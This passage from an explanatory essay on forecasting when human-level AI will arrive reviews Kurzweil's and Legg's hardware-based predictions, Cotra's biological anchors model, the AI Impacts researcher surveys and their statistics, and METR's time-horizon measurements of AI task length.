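The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the method to a wide audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections between neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020, and machines to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Ray Kurzweil*, that he first gave the 2029 date in the 1999 book and repeated it in 2005.

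Kurzweil bases only the earlier of the two dates on the hardware trend. He allows about another decade for the software, but trends in computer prices don't show how long the software should take.

The book also made many nearer-term predictions, and a lot of them failed. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *'Human' machines*, reported that he expected a "translating telephone" to be perfected within ten years, which would let a friend in Japan hear an English speaker's words in Japanese, in the speaker's own voice. Phones with a feature like that went on sale in 2025, about sixteen years late. He predicted that by 2019 computers would have largely disappeared into walls, furniture, clothing and bodies, and that people would control them mostly by gesture and speech and communicate mainly through three-dimensional displays in their glasses and contact lenses. In 2019, people mostly typed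 and tapped on phones.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI predictions, recruited volunteers to score the book's predictions. They judged about half of those for 2009 right and half wrong. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that 34 volunteers then judged 105 predictions for 2019 and rated more than half strongly wrong.

Kurzweil's failed predictions include the hardware date. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his target with an Apple desktop computer that cost more than $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations a second. The computer cost ten times too much and was too slow by a factor of more than 1,000. Even the RTX 5090 falls short by a factor of about 200 on ordinary arithmetic, although the lower-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use narrows the gap.

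Many of these misses concern what people would choose to wear or buy, so they are weaker evidence against Kurzweil's 2029 date than they appear. The hardware miss is more serious because he based his date for AI on his date for hardware. If computers capable of matching the brain arrive late and a machine still passes the Turing test on time, the hardware calculation will not explain why the forecast was right. Chatbots have already passed short versions of the test, though Kurzweil had a longer and harder one in mind.

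### Legg's 2028

Shane Legg read Kurzweil's book in about 2001. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that it convinced him computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that this would make scalable algorithms, which keep improving when given more computing power and data, increasingly valuable. More people would look for such algorithms, and each success would attract more investment. If the search succeeded, researchers in the 2020s would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected that to eventually make AGI possible.

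In his December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg plotted the speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers over 50 years and predicted about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. (Frontier, an American machine, officially passed that mark in 2022.) He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to prevent AGI and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms." His argument depends on people finding those algorithms and not on an estimate of the brain's computation, so an error in that estimate doesn't change the date.

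Legg looked to neuroscience for evidence on algorithms. The brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and AI researchers already understood that fairly well. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was much harder to understand. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

Legg's post put a 90% probability on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036. One reader, Carl Shulman, objected that anyone this confident needed to explain why equally knowledgeable people disagreed, and gave the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an example. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that the ones he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that his choice of whom to ask had probably biased the result. Shulman's objection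 still seems fair, because agreement within a small group that shares assumptions doesn't justify 90% confidence in an 18-year window.

Legg has kept close to this forecast since. In 2023 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI the same odds and expected full AGI three to six years after it, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

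Keeping the same odds of AGI by a fixed date, as years pass without it, requires new evidence. At the end of 2011 Legg described his forecast as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution starting then, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, has its median in 2027. It gives AGI about a 36% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and about a 57% chance by the end of 2028. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of its arriving by the end of 2028 would have fallen to (0.57 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about one in three. Legg said 50%, so he must have thought that progress in AI had raised the chance to that level.

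His 2011 forecast of a proto-AGI within eight years is easier to check. In 2022 his company, DeepMind, published Gato, a single neural network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm. Gato could not process sound, which was on his list, and it came more than two years after the deadline. The forecast was still fairly close for one made before the deep learning boom.

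### Does more computation bring the algorithm?

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a fast computer does nothing useful without the right program. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and supervised Moravec's doctorate, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough. He believed the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Trends in computer prices can't predict when such breakthroughs will come. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a related criticism of Kurzweil in 2011, which AI Impacts summarises as a disagreement about how fast brain science and AI were progressing.

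Supercomputers give the objection some support. The fastest passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, so anyone with enough money could meet Moravec's requirement, but nobody knew how to program one for human-level intelligence.

Moravec replied that computers became about 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers used the savings to buy cheaper machines and share them among more groups. He thought this explained why AI had made so little progress in that time. The power available to AI programs then began to double every year, and methods that had seemed hopeless started to work. For example, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed features at 10 MIPS, but could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he allowed that missing concepts might plausibly have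 held back reasoning, but called the same idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver more data each second than the computers of the time could handle.

Legg added that faster computers help researchers search for algorithms and let them use inefficient ones. In 2009 he cited a paper in which graphics cards trained deep neural networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. Three years later, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest after being trained on two graphics cards.

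AlexNet is good evidence for Moravec's side. Its training method, back-propagation, had existed for more than twenty years, and it became far more useful when researchers could run it on faster chips with more data. But the history doesn't show how long software should lag behind hardware, and forecasters disagreed. Kurzweil allowed about ten years and Moravec about twenty. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter, whose 2012 forecast was for not much later than the 2030s, thought software would not lag far behind.

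A simpler explanation for part of the delay is that learning takes computation too. A computer that matches the brain's speed is fast enough to run a mind that has already learned. But if a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years, and a computer of the same speed would need as long to do the same amount of work.

### Cotra's biological anchors

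In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, an explainer by the writer Scott Alexander. Cotra estimated how much computation training such a system would take, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. She measured computation in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs to train.

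Nobody knew how many FLOPs AGI would take, so Cotra used several guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

- **Lifetime:** the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood.
- **Evolution:** the computation done by all the animal nervous systems in our evolutionary history.
- **Genome:** the cost of training a neural network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes of information.
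- **Neural network:** the cost of training a network that runs at about the speed of a brain and learns at the rate typical of machine learning.

She split the last of these according to how long the system must act before it finds out how well it did, from seconds to years. This length greatly affects the estimate of training computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second and needs a trillion attempts to learn. Training takes 10²⁷ FLOPs if each attempt lasts a second, and nearly 10³² if each lasts a day.

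On the supply side, Cotra combined growth in spending, the falling price of computation and improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same result from fewer FLOPs. Forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute. Counting better algorithms as extra computation partly answers the objection about algorithms, but the model still assumes that they improve gradually and that no entirely new idea is necessary.

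Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. By early 2026 even 2040 looked late to many forecasters, and Alexander examined the reasons in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Crox reviewed a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, but most of the findings also apply to Cotra's version.

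Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow by about 30% a year but which grew by about 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

Alexander describes the gap in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². In a simplified calculation with constant growth from 2020, the date when the gap closes depends on the yearly multiple as follows.

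| Assumption about growth | Yearly multiple | Years to grow 10¹²-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's inputs | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The full models are more complicated, partly because spending can't grow at the same rate forever, so the gaps between these dates matter more than the dates themselves. Crox put the measured values into Davidson's full model and got a median of 2030. By comparison, a thousandfold error in an anchor moves the date by five to six years in the top row and by only about three in the bottom row.

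Cotra had warned readers about the weak input, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that a network from 2019 could match AlexNet with 44 times less training computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for AGI. She argued that researchers had been able to work directly on the image-recognition test, but nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a system that did not exist. Later research gave a reason to assume faster progress instead, because it measured much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

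The anchors may be unsound even if the growth rate is corrected. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that they were, because the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much a very different process will need. He also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) agrees, pointing out that nematodes, tiny worms, account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor. It also argues that averaging several guesses helps only if the process that produced them was reliable. Alexander argues in the anchors' defence that the extreme ones roughly cancel out, and that Cotra's dates would have barely changed if she had used only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days.

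That defence shows that the evolution anchor did little harm, but not that the middle anchor is right. No one can check the middle anchor until someone builds AGI and counts the FLOPs, so the recalculated date of 2030 combines a well-measured growth rate with a guess at how much computation AGI requires.

The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new methods have arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly through test-time compute, which means letting a model do more computation while it works on an answer. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* credits this with much of the recent speed-up. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the change is real but too small to be the kind of breakthrough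 Yudkowsky had in mind. One reader replied that test-time compute soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, which would limit how much of it developers can use.

Cotra's model also gave too little probability to early dates. Alexander notes that it gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by forecasters' current median date. A likely cause, which the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had identified about two years after the report came out, is that the model used single values instead of ranges for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the simplified calculation, letting yearly growth vary between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold spreads the date over a decade, even without uncertainty about the brain.

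## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys collect many AI researchers' estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. Respondents can reason from hardware, recent results or instinct, so surveys don't require a guess about how much computation intelligence takes, unlike the forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra. AI Impacts runs the longest series, and its best-known figure, from 2023, is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. AI Impacts calculated that year by fitting curves to the answers, and respondents never saw those curves.

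### How answers become a date

In its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities, and estimated how many years it would take for the event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half got fixed periods, for example 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the chance of the event happening within each. The organisers don't know which version produces better forecasts, so they give the two equal weight.

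Next they turn each person's three points into a full curve showing the probability that the event has happened by any given year. They use a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell shape that starts at the present and has a long tail into the future. Two numbers control its shape, so it can match any two of a person's points exactly but usually not all three. The software picks the curve with the smallest total squared error:

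(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Here each p is a probability the respondent gave and each q is the curve's value at the same year. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski objected that this measure of error treats a miss of five percentage points the same at every probability. A change from 99% to 94% makes someone six times as doubtful, while a change from 50% to 45% hardly affects their view. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve's value was 99.98%, which cut the chance of it not happening from one in ten to one in 5,000.

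Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed. Curve fitting misrepresents some individuals' answers, but it isn't the reason the headline date is 2047.

The last step has a much larger effect. For every future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of all the respondents' probabilities, and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Adamczewski also tried the median. With five invented respondents, the two can look like this:

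| Respondent | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100% |
| B | 95% | 100% |
| C | 5% | 95% |
| D | 5% | 90% |
| E | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 41% | 78% |
| **Median** | 5% | 95% |

A and B raise the mean in 2040, and E lowers it in 2100. Adamczewski found the same pattern in every question he examined, with the mean starting above the median and ending below it. A forecast built from means therefore gives more probability to very early and very late dates than one built from medians.

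Averaging the forecasts gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, but the median answer in the fixed-years group was only a 10% chance by 2033. Part of the difference arises because the fixed-probabilities group gave earlier dates. Most of the rest comes from the roughly one in seven fixed-years respondents who put the chance by 2033 at 50% or more.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not work, because respondents can enter any number and a few entered enormous ones. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000.

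Another option is to convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together and take the appropriate root. This geometric mean is much more sensitive to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric one is about 3.2%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric one falls to 1%. Adamczewski could not use this method unmodified because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% can make the result zero. He chose the median, but rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

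The respondents disagree widely. When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so an average in the middle matches very few people's opinions. The narrow band around the average curve in AI Impacts' charts shows only how precisely a large sample estimates the average, though a casual reader could take it for agreement. Respondents may not know how divided they are. 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

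### The record since 2006

The early polls were small, and most reached people who were already interested in the subject. An exception was a poll at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI as a field. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of participants said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at a conference on AGI, and the median respondent gave even odds of an AI passing the Turing test by 2040. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a 2011 conference in Oxford about human-level machine intelligence, and the median respondent gave even odds of it by 2050.

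Müller and Bostrom's polls of 2012 and 2013 show how much the choice of respondents can affect a median forecast. The pooled median of the 170 replies, from four groups, was 2040. But 72 of the replies came from people at AGI conferences, whose median was also 2040. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers had a median of 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes the polls as roughly a 50% chance by mid-century, which is closer to the most-cited researchers' median.

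| Year | Respondents | Number | Event | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AGI conference (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel) | 21 | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | Oxford conference (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Four groups (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
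| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences (AI Impacts) | 352 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences (AI Impacts) | 738 | HLMI, same wording | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal (AI Impacts) | 2,778 | HLMI, same wording | 2047 |
| 2024 | Authors at top AI venues (AI Impacts) | 1,580 | AI solves a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 |

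In 2016, AI Impacts asked about a harder event, and it asked ordinary machine learning researchers instead of people who attend conferences on AGI. The jump from 2040 to 2061 therefore doesn't mean that researchers had lost confidence since 2013.

The wording stayed the same from 2016, so changes in the forecasts are easier to interpret. (A different team ran a version in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 version reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI.) The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, a period that includes GPT-3, and then thirteen years earlier by the next survey, a little over a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two venues to six, but found no notable effect on opinion.

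The same respondents changed their forecasts for particular tasks only slightly. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, from folding laundry to proving theorems. The forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. If respondents had based their date for "every task" on their dates for separate tasks, the two should have moved by similar amounts. They may have revised their views mainly about tasks not on the list, but it seems more likely that answers to the HLMI question reflect a general impression of how fast AI is moving, and that ChatGPT changed that impression.

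AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. At least one forecast moved later, though. In 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank in 27 years, or about 2050, and in the 2024 survey the expected date was about four years later. Only around 250 people answered each task question in 2023, so the change may be noise, but it gives no sign that respondents foresaw what was about to happen in mathematics.

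### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts also asks when full automation of labour will be feasible. The combined answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 2023 answer is 69 years later than the same survey's date for HLMI.

Since occupations are made up of tasks, the chance of full automation by a given year should be at least about as high as the chance of HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI and the 774 who answered about full automation should have had similar opinions on average. The two groups' raw answers, reported by Adamczewski, are far apart in both versions of the question.

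| | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities: median wait for a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Fixed years: median chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Fixed years: median chance at the longest period offered | 50% within 40 years | 10% within 50 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the gap surprising and offers several possible causes without choosing between them. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who expects a world war or a ban on research might give a later date for full automation. But for a 50% chance within 40 years to become a 10% chance within 50, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevents automation at about 80%. Medians don't combine exactly in this way, but the required figure is so high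 that this explanation probably covers only a small part of the gap.

Respondents may also have read "occupation" as including physical work and "task" as mainly desk work, but their other answers don't fit this explanation well. When AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which involves much more manual work, came third with 56. Other respondents may have ignored the instruction to consider only what is feasible, and given a date for when employers would replace all workers.

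The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the later dates given for full automation. Before giving those dates, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be automated last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". AI Impacts could test this by asking a random group about full automation without the preceding questions.

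If that is the cause, we still can't tell which date is better. Thinking about hard cases may correct a hasty answer, or it may make people fix on one job they can't imagine a machine doing. The longest predicted wait for any of the 39 separate tasks in the 2023 survey was 27 years, for the mathematics problem. For 2116 to be right, some part of human work would have to take another 66 years after that, and AI Impacts' list contains no such task.

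The two ways of asking about HLMI itself also produced different forecasts, though the gap is smaller. Respondents given fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance in 17 years, or 2040, while those given fixed years reached it in 34 years, or 2057. The 2047 figure combines the two groups' answers.

Adamczewski proposes treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers. With his other changes, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date. He favors pooling partly because of how the 2023 survey is cited. Of 20 articles citing it, seven gave a date for either event; six gave only the date for the tasks question (HLMI), and one gave both. Pooling stops readers from picking the number they prefer, but if one of the wordings misleads respondents, the pooled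 date contains a good part of the error.

The 2047 and 2116 dates are both unreliable, because a change of wording that should make almost no difference shifts the answer by 69 years. Comparisons between survey years are more reliable, since the wording and its effects stay the same. Both versions of the HLMI question gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022, so the move towards earlier dates was real.

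### Forecasts that have come due

HLMI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check those dates yet, but forecasts for individual tasks can be tested sooner. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, within a year, build a system that does it, even if no lab chooses to.

| Task | Survey | Year of 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Late |
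| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Build a payment processing website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | On time or early: coding agents can do this now |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model without help | 2023 | By 2028 | On time or early, likewise |
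| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2023 | 2045 | About 19 years early |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | About 2054 | About 28 years early |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due |

The forecast for folding laundry was too optimistic. In 2023, a year after the predicted date, respondents still expected it to happen in the future, though within ten years. They were right or a few years too cautious about essays and everyday programming, but wrong by decades about mathematics.

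The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the December 2024 survey. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this result with the survey's forecast of 2054. He writes that AI "seems to have" solved the problem and that formal validation could take several years. But the survey question covered long-standing problems in general, with the Millennium problems as an example, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

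The respondents' median wait was about 29 years, but the result came after 21 months. An event that arrives before the median date does not prove that the forecast was bad. However, if the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median wait of 29 years would imply a probability of only 1 − 2^(−1.75/29), or about 4%, that one would come within 21 months. A forecaster who thought the chance would start low and grow as AI improved, as most people would, should have given less than that. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. The specialists in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) did better, with a median of 60% by 2040, though their question also counted AI that only gave substantial help.

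The respondents gave separate dates for the Putnam, publishable theorems and a great unsolved problem, and all three came decades earlier than predicted. Because the three are closely related, the misses count as something like one large error. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because software can check a proof automatically and a developer can train a model on millions of attempts. An error of 28 years in mathematics therefore doesn't mean that the date for wiring a house is also 28 years too late.

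The case for 2116 is weaker because respondents most often named computing and mathematics as work that would be among the last to be automated, and AI has since advanced fastest in those areas. Moravec had guessed the order better in 1998, when he put physical and social skills last. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI includes both. A first prototype could do without the physical skills, so the survey's record on cognitive tasks is more relevant to it. When respondents were wrong about those tasks, they mostly predicted dates that were too late.

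### Who answers, and whether to ask them

In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, and 15% took part. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that such a low response rate makes the results doubtful. Researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the invitation, and they would probably have answered differently.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies in its *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal or good for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but rates fall as the mailing list grows, and the expected rate for a list of more than 20,000 people is about 10%. To attract people without strong opinions, AI Impacts wrote individually to every author it could reach, paid respondents about $50 each, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least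 one question, 95% reached the end.

Grace compares AI Impacts' response rate favourably with that of a rival survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which she puts at 4%. The paper reports 7.6%. That figure counts everyone who started the survey, 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited, while the 4% counts only the 4,260 responses used in the final analysis (4.3%). AI Impacts has the higher rate on either count, perhaps because O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay participants.

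Much of Grace's reply concerns the survey's questions about human extinction rather than timelines. Her best evidence against bias is that respondents who had hardly thought about advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else, but this doesn't show that their timelines were also the same.

Most groups responded at similar rates, but people who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest. A representative sample would therefore have produced a slightly earlier date. People who didn't respond may also differ in ways nobody measured, but even the full eleven-year gap between these two large groups is smaller than the seventeen-year difference made by the wording of the HLMI question alone.

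The choice of whom to invite may be a bigger problem than the response rate. AI Impacts samples researchers who have published papers, but frontier companies publish only part of their work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than frontier lab staff that AI research could set off explosive growth. Lab staff see unreleased models, but their careers and shares depend on fast progress, so it isn't obvious which group's forecasts should carry more weight.

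In a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents who doubted that present methods are enough could still expect AGI by 2035 if they also expected somebody to find the missing idea.

O'Donovan and colleagues doubt that anyone should ask researchers for dates. They argue that the AI Impacts questions treat respondents as though they had privileged access to the future, and that a single probability conceals the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science. They note that sociologists of technology expect the people closest to a technology to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. AI Impacts accepts that its respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and describes the results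 as rough estimates. Grace defends the surveys by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to. Surveys are worth repeating because they show what researchers believe and how those beliefs change, but that doesn't make the beliefs good predictions. In December 2024, more than a thousand people who had published at the field's best venues, and were among the best-informed in the world about AI, gave a median date of about 2054 for a result that came less than two years later.

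## Forecasts from measured trends in ability

A forecaster can measure how fast AI is improving by giving the same tests to systems from different years, whereas survey respondents have to guess. The forecaster then fits a curve to the results and extends it to a level that they take to mean AGI, or a step towards it. Measurements are a firmer starting point than opinions, but the forecast date also depends on the choice of curve and level, which the measurements don't determine.

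Few tests stay useful long enough to measure a trend in ability. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading systems all score close to the maximum and can no longer be distinguished by their scores. Two measures cover longer periods: the time horizon, from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

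### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Its conference paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model.

For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks:

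- 66 short software tasks, the quickest of which take a person about a second
- 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from a collection called HCAST
- 5 machine learning research problems, from a collection called RE-Bench

Every task has clear instructions and a program that scores the answer, and must be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour.

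According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed on its tasks are contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, who get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

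Each AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting p to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

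Suppose two AIs both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but β is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Their 80% horizons are then 3 hours and 1.2 hours, so anyone who needs reliable work would much prefer the first.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who were timed were new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

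### Doubling times and error bars

METR's first results showed the horizon of the best AIs doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Progress then seemed to speed up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, August 2025).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then revised the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. This raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

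| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original figures for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the AIs themselves had not changed. This made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

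| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
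| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 (measured) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

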